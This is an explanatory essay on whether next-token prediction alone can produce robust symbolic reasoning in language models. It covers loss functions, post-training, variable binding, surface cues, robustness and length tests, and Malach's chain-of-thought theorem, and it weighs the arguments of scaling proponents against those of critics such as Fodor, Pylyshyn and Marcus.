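# Can next-word prediction alone produce robust symbolic reasoning? Scale, emergent abilities and chain-of-thought

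## What next-token training does, and what robust symbolic reasoning means

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called "weights". Developers first train the models to predict the next word, over trillions of words of text, and then train them further in other ways. The finished systems write software and prove theorems, and few people now deny that word prediction supplies much of the ability. People disagree about how much prediction can achieve by itself, and especially about whether it can teach a network to apply a rule reliably to cases unlike any in its training text.

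The debate predates today's language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that symbolic systems explain this link while neural networks do not. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that neural networks still haven't met this objection. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, describes the playing field as "now heavily stacked in favor of the subsymbolic", meaning networks without explicit symbols. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because the two camps use words differently. Reversing a list is about the simplest task on which they can disagree. Given *cat dog sun*, the right answer is *sun dog cat*.

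### Tokens and the loss

Language models read and write tokens. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), defines a token as a word or part of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but a twelve-word German title in the book is split into 27 tokens.

During training, the network receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The training program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

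Suppose that the training text contains a reversed list, that each item is one token, and that a half-trained network gives these (invented) probabilities to the three tokens of the answer:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat dog sun reversed is | sun | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cat dog sun reversed is sun | dog | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| cat dog sun reversed is sun dog | cat | 0.9 | 0.11 |

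The average loss is 0.34. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the three steps, each conditional on everything before it: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The three losses add up to 1.02, which is −ln 0.36, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the text.

In the second row, the network receives the correct token, *sun*, regardless of what it would have predicted. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing. In use, the model instead adds each token it picks to the text it reads next, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it.

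The loss measures agreement with the text and has no separate term for truth. If the corpus contains an incorrectly reversed list, training pushes the network towards that mistake as strongly as it would towards a correct answer. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the loss on the training data is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token followed each context in the corpus. A table of those frequencies would meet this condition, but it would have no entry for a context that never occurred, and the loss does not determine what the model should predict there. Nearly every long passage is new, and what a network does with one depends on its size and design, the variety of its data and how long it trains. The debate over whether networks learn rules concerns how they handle such passages.

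### From base model to chat and reasoning model

This stage produces a base model, which is trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT, where the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road," a reasonable continuation but not a translation. A user can still get useful results from a base model by writing a prompt that makes the answer the likely continuation, for instance by including two or three solved list reversals before the new list.

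Post-training covers everything done to the base model afterwards. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. The method is still next-token prediction, but the loss applies only to the response. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even calls this step no different from pretraining. Next, in preference alignment, people or another model pick the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen one more likely. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to problems that a program can check. Reversal would suit this stage well, since a one-line program can check the result. This last stage produces reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought (intermediate steps) before they answer.

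McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, explains that pretraining makes a token more likely because it came next in some existing text, while reinforcement learning makes it more likely because the sequence containing it earned a reward. Similarly, one chess program might learn to guess a grandmaster's next move and another might learn which moves win. Both may output one move at a time, but nobody would call the second a move predictor. A chat model's success at reversal is therefore poor evidence about next-token prediction alone. Base models and small networks that researchers train from scratch provide cleaner evidence.

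### Variables, roles and rules

For a list of n items x_1, x_2, … x_n, the reversed list y follows the rule

y_k = x_(n+1−k)

With n = 3 this gives y_1 = x_3, y_2 = x_2 and y_3 = x_1. The rule doesn't mention cats or dogs. The x's are variables, each position is a role, and the tokens fill the roles. Symbolic reasoning means applying a rule defined over variables and their relations, so that the rule applies in the same way whichever items fill them. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, the mark of such an operation is that it treats familiar and unfamiliar items alike.

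To apply the rule, a system has to keep track of which item fills which role, which is called variable binding. *Cat dog sun* and *sun dog cat* contain the same items and differ only in their bindings, much as "the dog chased the cat" differs from "the cat chased the dog". In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, Hummel and Heaton (2025) argue that bindings must be dynamic, meaning that a system can make and dissolve them as needed without changing the role or the filler. *Lion* must be the same symbol in "the lion is larger than the monkey" and in "the lion preys on the monkey". With such bindings, a system can draw inferences from roles alone. If x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z, whatever x, y and z are.

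*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) reduces Marcus's demands to conditions that list reversal meets. One can define reversal without knowing the variable's current value, and it makes the same structural change for every value. One can also recover from the output which value belonged to which variable, because reversing the list again restores the original.

Marcus's chapter argues that a network that spreads each variable over many units *can* represent a rule of this kind but does not have to, and that whether it does depends on training. This is a weaker claim than the one critics of neural networks are sometimes credited with. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) has since reported that a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, learned to bind variables with no symbolic operations built in.

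### Memorized answers and surface cues

A system can reverse lists correctly without using the rule, most crudely by storing the answers. For lists of three digits, a table needs only 1,000 rows, and a model with that table would make no mistakes on them. Storing every answer quickly becomes impractical as the vocabulary grows. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens yields about 33 trillion lists of three, while the training corpus of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, contained a little over 15 trillion tokens. So a model that reverses arbitrary lists of three tokens is doing something other than looking them up.

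Surface cues are harder to rule out. A surface cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. In an example from Marcus, a learner sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then answer for 1111. People answer 1111, but some networks answer 1110, which fits the training pairs equally well because the last digit was always 0. Similarly, if a network is trained to reverse lists but sees only palindromes, copying each list scores exactly as well as reversing it.

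Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, deliberately built such a trap. They trained small transformers on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. The network saw one complete example made of arbitrary tokens, then the first two tokens of another, and had to supply the third. In one condition, half of the vocabulary appeared only in the A role and half only in the B role, so a token's identity revealed its role. All the networks scored near the ceiling on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers then swapped the roles, networks trained with two rules and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with larger vocabularies still answered correctly, although all had been trained with the same loss and only the data differed.

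Cues also matter in large current models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on deciding how one sentence bears on another. With every noun deleted, the models kept 50 to 75 percent of their above-chance accuracy on new items written in the style of an older benchmark, and 37 to 57 percent on new items written to be free of its cues. No model had seen any of these items, so they could not have memorised the answers. The models evidently relied on the nouns less than they should have.

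Suppose a language has just four sentences: "a relates to a", "a relates to b", "b relates to a" and "b relates to b". A system that merely lists them would behave perfectly, but it would not explain why the set is complete. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore caution that perfect behavior would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, which was why minds come with the whole set. Behavior can show that a network's reasoning is robust, but whether it is also symbolic depends on what happens inside the network.

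### Three tests of robustness

Reasoning is robust if it keeps working when the content, wording, format or length of a problem changes. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this, used in a competition where entrants predict whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after the problem is rewritten. The organizers take a mathematics problem that the model always solves and make several versions of it by rephrasing it, renaming things, moving it to another setting, adding distracting material or introducing typing errors. If the worst version lowers accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points, the answer counts as robust. If it lowers accuracy by 25 points or more, the answer counts as spurious, and anything in between gets no label. For example, if accuracy falls from 100 percent to 95 on the rephrased version and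 to 70 on the version with distracting material, the answer is spurious, because only the largest drop counts.

The most direct way to test whether a model applies a rule over variables is to give it new content. For reversal, this means using items that the model is unlikely to have seen together. Invented words tend to break into several tokens each, which makes the list longer as well as less familiar. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones and asked the same reasoning questions; performance fell significantly for all nine models. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edited a number in each problem. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning still gave the old, now incorrect answer in about 30 percent of cases, and did so less often when they could write out new reasoning. *Robust Reasoning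 Benchmark* (2026) observes that new numbers alter the mathematical constraints themselves, so the edited problem may simply be harder, a complication that does not arise with reversal.

Irrelevant changes in wording should not change the answer. "Write these backwards" and "give the list from last to first" mean the same thing, and an added detail about who wrote the list should make no difference. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant facts to Bengali word problems. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, a small model from 2024, dropped from 53.7 to 13.0 percent on one set, and reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points. Newer systems tested on harder problems appear less sensitive to irrelevant changes. In the competition's olympiad sample, surface rewrites were decisive in 10 percent of cases or fewer, according to Ishraq and colleagues, though only seven problems qualified. Adding a premise that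 contradicted the rest of the problem was decisive in 43 percent. Such a premise changes the substance of the problem, so failing to notice it is a different fault from being misled by a change in wording.

A lookup table of training examples always fails on inputs longer than those it contains. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) defines length generalization as correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. In a typical protocol, from *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), a model trains on problems shorter than 20 and is tested on lengths from 20 to 60, and an answer counts as right only if the entire output is right. Under this scoring, accuracy falls with length even if the error rate per token stays the same. A model that gets each token right 99 percent of the time will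 produce a perfect list of 20 about 82 percent of the time and a perfect list of 60 about 55 percent of the time. A gentle decline with length is therefore compatible with the model having learned the rule, while a collapse just past the longest training example suggests that it never did.

Testing a model on inputs "longer than in training" also requires knowing how long the training inputs were. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained networks to capitalize and reverse strings of up to 16 characters, and to do each operation alone on strings of up to 32, to see whether the greater length would carry over to the combined task. When a model is trained on much of the web, nobody can say with confidence how long the longest reversed list in its training data was.

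### What "alone" can mean

The claim that next-token prediction alone is enough has several readings, and writers on both sides use evidence for one in support of another.

On the most generous reading, only the loss is fixed, and the trainer may pick any data. The corpus could consist of nothing but reversed lists of every length, with the steps written out. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that, with chain-of-thought, even linear next-token predictors, which are far simpler than transformers, can compute anything a Turing machine can, including the reversal of a list. Li and Webb found that, with varied enough synthetic data, even plain multilayer perceptrons, the older networks that Marcus had criticized, showed signs of a symbolic solution. This reading also allows any amount of instruction tuning, since that uses the same loss. The answer to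 the question is then very nearly a theorem, but it tells us little about what models will learn from web pages.

Rothschild means something more demanding when he writes that exposure to large amounts of text "can alone unlock significant cognitive abilities". He is referring to ordinary text that people wrote for their own purposes. The category has no sharp boundary, because ordinary text includes question-and-answer lists and a great deal of computer code, but a developer who adds a million worked reversals has clearly gone outside it.

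The strictest reading of "alone" keeps the next-token loss and ordinary text, and also rules out help from careful prompting, reinforcement learning, tools or a special architecture. Sullivan and Elsayed (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Act as Symbolic Reasoners?*, reviewed 14 papers, of which eight attached a separate symbolic module and five relied on elaborate prompts. They took this as a hint that the model can't reason symbolically by itself, but called the question open. Some of these exclusions are more reasonable than others. Excluding prompts is less reasonable because a prompt changes no weights, so whatever it brings out must already have been in the model in some form. Excluding tools is more reasonable because a model can reverse a list of a million items by writing and running one line of Python, but the Python interpreter does the reversing. Every model needs an architecture,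 so that exclusion can only mean "nothing beyond the usual transformer".

People who think prediction is enough usually mean prediction of ordinary text at very large scale, and they allow prompting and chain-of-thought. Some go further. Rothschild, for example, says the arrival of reasoning models supports his conclusions. Critics usually hold to the strict reading. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus classes Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as neurosymbolic, a neural network joined to conventional symbolic code, and credits the symbolic part with doing more than "scaling alone" could. He also applies the harder standard of robustness. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he complains that neural networks' generalizations tend to break down outside the distribution of their training data.

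Suppose a reasoning model correctly reverses 500 invented words after writing out its steps. Some people will credit its ability to generate one token after another, and others will credit reinforcement learning. Deciding between these explanations requires giving the base model the same test.

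## The case that prediction at scale is enough

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known defence of this view in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. Speaking to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he described a detective novel full of characters and clues. On the last page the detective is about to name the culprit, and a network reading the book has to predict the name. To do much better than chance, it has to use the clues. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he concludes that a network that predicts such words more accurately understands the text better. He also calls more accurate prediction perhaps the most important difference between GPT-4 and the earlier ChatGPT.

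His wider argument, as he told Huang, is that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that compresses text very well must represent whatever produced it. OpenAI had early evidence for this from a small network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, although the network had not been trained to do this. In the same month as his conversation with Huang, Sutskever told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he defended the approach on practical grounds, saying that nobody has a clean definition of understanding, but anyone can measure prediction error and train a network to reduce it.

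Critics often argue that predicting the next word is too simple a goal to produce reasoning. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) respond with a comparison to evolution. Its goals amount to survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to complex processing, but not that next-token training does. Evolution also shaped animals living in the world, whereas a language model learns from text.

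Sutskever's claims were also more qualified than the slogans drawn from them. He told Huang that the networks' reasoning still lagged behind their other abilities and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to their usefulness. He expected a second stage of training to make them more reliable, but said this stage communicated what people want from the network and taught it no new knowledge. On this account, the network learns its abilities through prediction, and later training guides how it uses them.

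### Next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts

One common objection is that a system that writes one token at a time cannot plan. The chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, gives a partial answer, because it holds for any probability distribution P over texts x_1, x_2, … x_n:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

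This identity applies even to the distribution of texts that a careful mathematician would write, so producing tokens one at a time does not limit which texts a model can produce, or how often it produces them.

The correct probabilities for the next word also depend on what comes later. Suppose that 70 percent of the texts in a tiny corpus read "a cat" and 30 percent read "an owl". The correct probability for "an" as the first word is 0.3, because "owl" follows in 30 percent of the texts. If a network assigns this probability, its prediction in effect already reflects the noun.

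The identity guarantees only that the right probabilities exist, and they may be very hard to compute. For example, a corpus might consist of documents that each give a large number followed by its two prime factors. A writer can easily produce these documents by picking two primes and multiplying them, but predicting the factors requires factoring the number, which becomes difficult much faster than multiplication as the numbers grow.

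The probabilities may also be impossible to learn from the available text, because the loss doesn't determine what to predict in contexts that never occurred, and the chain rule doesn't favour a predictor that has learned the underlying rule.

### Text as a very large collection of exercises

The next step in the argument is that text contains solved problems, so a network lowers its loss by solving them. Jason Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, a post he wrote while at OpenAI, calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" and illustrates the idea with sentences of this kind:

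| Text so far | Better and worse next words | What the choice exercises |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Denmark is | Copenhagen, London | world knowledge |
| A Spanish dictionary translates "pretty" as | bonita, hola | translation |
| Answers to a test for six-year-olds: 3 + 8 + 4 = | 15, 11 | arithmetic |

Nobody has to label these sentences or even know they are in the corpus. Wei is more cautious about reasoning than about grammar or facts, and says that prediction teaches "perhaps even reasoning".

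The idea goes back at least to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), which introduced GPT-2. The paper speculated that a large enough model would learn to carry out the tasks that appear in text, because doing so would improve its predictions. It also argued that a network that predicts every token as well as possible must predict the answers to a labelled task as well as possible, because training on that task uses the same loss as next-token training but counts only the answer tokens.

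GPT-3, released in 2020, supported the speculation. In *Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that did much to popularise the case for scale, Gwern points out that GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and, though trained only to predict the next word of Internet text, could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after reading a few examples in its prompt.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* acknowledges a gap in the argument about shared solutions, which is that training may never reach the best one. In preliminary experiments, large models learned the tasks much more slowly than models trained directly on the answers. A network of limited size may also reach a lower total prediction error by neglecting the answers.

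A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive to solve the mystery can be. Suppose the detective novel is 100,000 tokens long and has five equally likely suspects. A network that cannot solve the mystery gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.2, so its loss on that token is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Solving the mystery perfectly would reduce the total loss over the book by 1.61. A slightly better grasp of the author's style might lower the loss by only 0.001 per token, but that would reduce the total by 100. A network could also improve its guess without using the clues, for example by learning that the least suspicious character tends to be guilty.

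Wei makes a similar point in the slides for a talk, *Intuitions on language models*, where he expresses overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy on each task. His illustrative weights are one in a thousand for grammar, one in ten thousand for mathematics and one in a million for spatial reasoning. With these weights, going from zero to perfect accuracy in mathematics would raise overall accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.

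Wei replies by appealing to scale. He guesses that a small network has to use its few parameters for simple correlations, while a large one has capacity left for complicated ones, so hard tasks improve after easy ones have levelled off, some of them suddenly. This fits the general pattern of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It also means that a model has an incentive to reason only once easier improvements run out, and Wei's argument doesn't specify the size at which that happens.

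### Training on the whole text or only on the answers

If the answers contribute so little to the total loss, training might work better with a loss computed only on the answers. Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*. They trained GPT-2 networks with 125 million parameters from scratch on question-and-answer problems, computing the loss on every token in one condition and only on the answer in the other.

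The main dataset, PrOntoQA, consists of invented facts followed by a question. In one problem, the facts include that felpuses are not fast and that Fae is a felpus, and the question is whether "Fae is fast" is true. The training data had 500,000 such problems, with no reasoning steps written out, and guessing would score 50 percent. The networks trained only on answers learned faster at first but stopped at about 80 percent accuracy, while those trained on every token eventually reached 100 percent.

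Two variants tested whether the networks had learned the rule or a surface cue. In the first, each question always had the same answer in the training data, and the test paired the same questions with facts that made the opposite answer correct. Networks trained on answers alone started near 100 percent accuracy and then declined as they memorized the pairings, while those trained on every token stayed near 100 percent for much longer. In the second, the test questions did not occur in the training data. On problems needing one step of deduction, networks trained on every token reached nearly 100 percent, and those trained on answers alone reached about 70. Both did poorly on problems needing two steps.

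Another experiment tested whether the networks would follow the rule or copy an exception planted in the training data. The networks saw numbers followed by pairs of operations, such as C (subtract 2) and D (subtract 8). C followed by D should subtract 10, but in the training data it subtracted 6. D followed by C never appeared. If the number is 65, the rule gives 55 for this unseen pair, and copying the exception gives 59. The researchers set the initial weights at a scale they expected to favour copying, yet the networks trained on every token tended to follow the rule, and did so more consistently with more layers.

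Lin and colleagues think that the unpredictable tokens in the questions act as noise that makes memorization harder. But the facts in a PrOntoQA problem are not pure noise, and predicting them may also train the network to keep track of names. The extra tokens helped in either case, and when the researchers trained a network first on everything except the answers and then on the answers alone, it also reached 100 percent.

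The advantage shrank or disappeared on text classification, and when training started from a pretrained GPT-2, the model learned faster with the answer-only loss. More importantly for the argument about scale, both conditions used only logic problems as training data. The study is good evidence that the next-token loss is not a handicap for learning rules, but it does not show how much logic a network learns when such problems are rare in web text.

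### Malach's theorem

Some tokens take a lot of computation to predict. In one of Wei's examples, a multiple-choice question asks for the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³ / 8, and the next token is the letter of the right option. The expression in the outer brackets is 22, its cube is 10,648, an eighth of that is 1,331, and the square of 1,331 is 1,771,561. A network that has to answer immediately must do all of this arithmetic before it writes anything. If the text contains the intermediate values, each prediction requires only a small part of the computation.

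Eran Malach, a researcher at Harvard, turned this observation into a theorem in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. It states that for any function a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute efficiently, there is a dataset that can train a next-token predictor to approximate the function well. The predictor can even be linear, meaning it scores each possible next token with a weighted sum over the tokens so far and picks the highest score.

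This is surprising because linear predictors can't compute even some simple functions. The usual example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose a linear predictor outputs 1 when w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The input 00 requires b < 0. The inputs 10 and 01 require w_1 + b ≥ 0 and w_2 + b ≥ 0, and adding these gives w_1 + w_2 + b ≥ −b > 0. But the input 11 requires w_1 + w_2 + b < 0, so no choice of w_1, w_2 and b computes XOR.

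One intermediate token removes the problem. The predictor first outputs z, which is 1 if x_1 + x_2 is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then outputs the answer, which is 1 if x_1 + x_2 − 2z is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

| x_1, x_2 | z | x_1 + x_2 − 2z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both steps are linear. The predictor can go beyond linear functions because choosing an output turns a score into a 0 or 1, which the next step uses as input.

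Malach defines the length complexity of a family of functions, for a given class of predictors, as the smallest T such that, for every function in the family, some predictor in the class gives the right value as its T-th token on every input. The intermediate tokens can be anything. Linear predictors need two tokens to compute XOR, so the length complexity in that case is 2.

Parity extends XOR to longer inputs and is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. A linear predictor can find it by writing the number of 1s in binary, starting with the leftmost digit. If five of seven bits are 1s, the first token is 1 because 5 is at least 4. The remainder, 1, is less than 2, so the second token is 0. The third token is 1 because the remainder is at least 1, and this last digit is the parity. Seven bits need three tokens and 1,000 bits need only ten, because the number of tokens grows with the logarithm of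 the input length.

The problem is much harder without the intermediate tokens. If the learner sees only inputs and answers and doesn't know which input bits matter, earlier results show that a broad family of methods, including variants of gradient descent, needs on the order of 2^n steps for n bits. When the data includes the intermediate tokens, each reasoning step is an ordinary linear classification problem.

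More powerful predictors need fewer tokens but are harder to train. One example is a predictor that can take the parity of up to k earlier tokens in one step. With k = 2, it can find the parity of 64 bits in 63 tokens, and its first step is to choose among about 2,000 possible subsets. With k = 64, it needs only one token, but there are 2^64 possible subsets, or about 18 quintillion. In general, the number of tokens shrinks in proportion to k, while learning gets exponentially harder as k grows.

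The proof for arbitrary functions follows the same pattern. For inputs of a fixed length, any efficient program translates into a circuit of simple gates, each of which checks whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If the gates are ordered so that each comes after the ones that feed it, and each gate's output is written as a token, then every token is a linear threshold function of the earlier ones. If there are T tokens and each step goes wrong with probability at most ε/T, the whole chain goes wrong with probability at most ε. For example, an error rate of at most 0.01 percent per step keeps the failure rate of a 100-token chain at or below 1 percent.

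Malach also tested the idea on multiplication. He trained a simple network with 775 million parameters on products of two four-digit numbers, with the long multiplication written out. The network had no attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate tokens to each other. It got the entire answer right on 96.9 percent of the products held out of training. The 2023 version of GPT-4, without this training, got 5.3 percent right.

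### What the theorem requires of the data

The theorem requires data that few corpora contain. Every training text must include the output of every gate, always in the same order, and some linear predictor must be able to reproduce all these tokens. The proof obtains such texts by running a predictor that already simulates the desired program. So the theorem shows that next-token training can copy a procedure from complete records of its execution, but not that it can discover a procedure nobody has written down. Malach acknowledges that the difficulty now lies in the data, and that collecting such long sequences could be costly or impossible.

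The guarantee also does not establish robustness. It applies only to inputs of one fixed length, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the linear predictors have separate weights for each position. A predictor trained on the parity of 64 bits has no weight for a 65th. The multiplication experiment has the same limitation, because its test problems were new but the same size as the training problems, four digits by four. Length generalization has to come from the design of the network or the variety of its training data.

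Ordinary text includes worked solutions, in textbooks, forums and program code, but people leave out steps that they expect readers to fill in. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) measured how much difference the missing steps make to a predictor, using the entropy, or uncertainty, of next-token predictions by Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The entropy on worked solutions to grade-school word problems was about a tenth of that on Wikipedia text. When the model had to predict the answer directly, it was about as uncertain as it was about ordinary prose.

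Networks can sometimes learn without seeing the intermediate steps, however. Those in the reasoning-bias study learned to answer two-step PrOntoQA problems without seeing a written deduction, but they struggled with new questions. For parity over many bits, omitting the steps makes learning practically impossible for standard methods. Most reasoning in web text lies somewhere between these extremes, and how much of it a network can learn probably depends on how long the omitted calculations are and how often similar ones appear in full.

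A model that writes out its steps still needs enough data to learn to take them well. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which a model estimates the weights of a linear equation from examples in its prompt and refines the estimate with each reasoning step. More steps continue to reduce the error when pretraining data and examples are plentiful, but when either is scarce, the improvement stops or further steps amplify the error. The model is far simpler than a language model, but the result shows that a longer chain cannot always make up for a shortage of training data.

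Sutskever has since become more doubtful about scale. In November 2025 he told Patel that the supply of pretraining data is "very clearly finite" and that he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, but does less well in later work than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. He still credited pretraining with capturing much of what people think and do.

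This is less of a reversal than it may seem. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he had already said that the data would run out one day and that the existing approach was probably not the final form of human-level AI. Asked about multi-step reasoning, he predicted that better base models and "special training" would both improve it.

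## The case that prediction alone falls short

Critics of next-token training make a strong claim and a moderate one. The strong claim is that prediction teaches a network statistical associations, which no amount of text or computing power will turn into rules. The moderate claim is that prediction supplies many of the pieces of reasoning, such as facts, familiar procedures and the ability to continue a pattern, but that something else has to combine them. That could be a person's prompt, a conventional program or another kind of training. Gary Marcus has written in support of both claims at different times.

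### Systematicity and variables

The strong claim goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which responded to connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind as a network of simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the premise that mental abilities come in related groups. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and anyone who can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude P from "P and Q". They called this property systematicity.

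A symbolic system is systematic because of how it builds thoughts. It has one symbol for each person and one for seeing, and it places the people's symbols in the roles of seer and seen. If it can represent "John saw Mary", it already has everything it needs to represent "Mary saw John". In many networks of the 1980s, by contrast, a single unit could stand for a whole thought, and the connections determined which thoughts led to which others. Such a network could have a unit for "John saw Mary" and none for "Mary saw John". Training might supply both, but the link between them would then depend on the training examples.

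Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists faced a dilemma. If a network's representations have parts that it can recombine, the network is a symbolic system implemented in neural hardware, and the symbols explain its success. If they do not, its systematicity is unexplained. Their argument leaves open whether a network could learn to behave systematically, so it is weaker than the strong claim about prediction. It also fits today's models less well, since a transformer keeps a separate representation for each token of a sentence.

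Marcus turned the argument into a claim about learning. The network described earlier was trained to copy binary numbers that always ended in 0, such as 1010, and then answered 1110 to the input 1111. In the simplest networks, each output unit has its own incoming connections, and training adjusts them using only that unit's errors. The unit for the last digit learned to output 0 because its target was always 0 in training. It could not use what the other three units had learned about copying. A person learns one rule, "the output is the same as the input", and applies it to every position.

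In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues published evidence that infants also learn such rules. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard new syllables, and paid attention for longer when the pattern changed to ABB, as in "wo fe fe". Li and Webb's transformers also applied these two patterns to tokens in new roles when the vocabulary was large enough. That result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, though the researchers chose the training data.

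### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how words combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. This objection differs from Fodor and Pylyshyn's. A one-line program that reverses lists applies its rule perfectly without any representation of what *cat* refers to, so a lack of meaning does not by itself prevent symbolic reasoning.

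In looser use, a stochastic parrot is a system that can only repeat likely continuations. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give a counterexample in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a base model answers 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must have picked up the altered rule, a + b + 1, from the two examples. The researchers conclude that the view of language models as stochastic parrots is false.

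The example proves a little less than that. After those two examples, 12 is probably the most likely next token, so a model that outputs it is doing what its training rewarded. The parrot view's mistake is assuming that finding the most likely token never requires finding a rule.

By November 2026 the phrase "stochastic parrots" had become a joke. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, in response to news that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A system that only repeated existing text could not have produced a proof that nobody had written. But the models also had post-training, a proof checker and a mathematician's help,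 so the proof is poor evidence about what prediction achieves alone.

### Marcus's position in 2026

Marcus came close to the strong claim in *Math is hard* (2023), a post he subtitled with the claim that language models "still don't truly understand multiplication", however much data developers train them on. He was discussing MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. He wrote that a 70 percent success rate would be excellent for basketball free throws but is terrible for multiplication, where nobody gets credit for coming close. Early in 2025, he argued in the Fortune article *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability.

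Marcus has never wanted to abandon neural networks. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* describes his thirty years of arguing for combining them with the symbolic tradition, in which variables stand for abstractions and programs operate on them. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls this combination the most promising path to robust reasoning and points to the persistent difficulty of getting large models to reason reliably with symbols.

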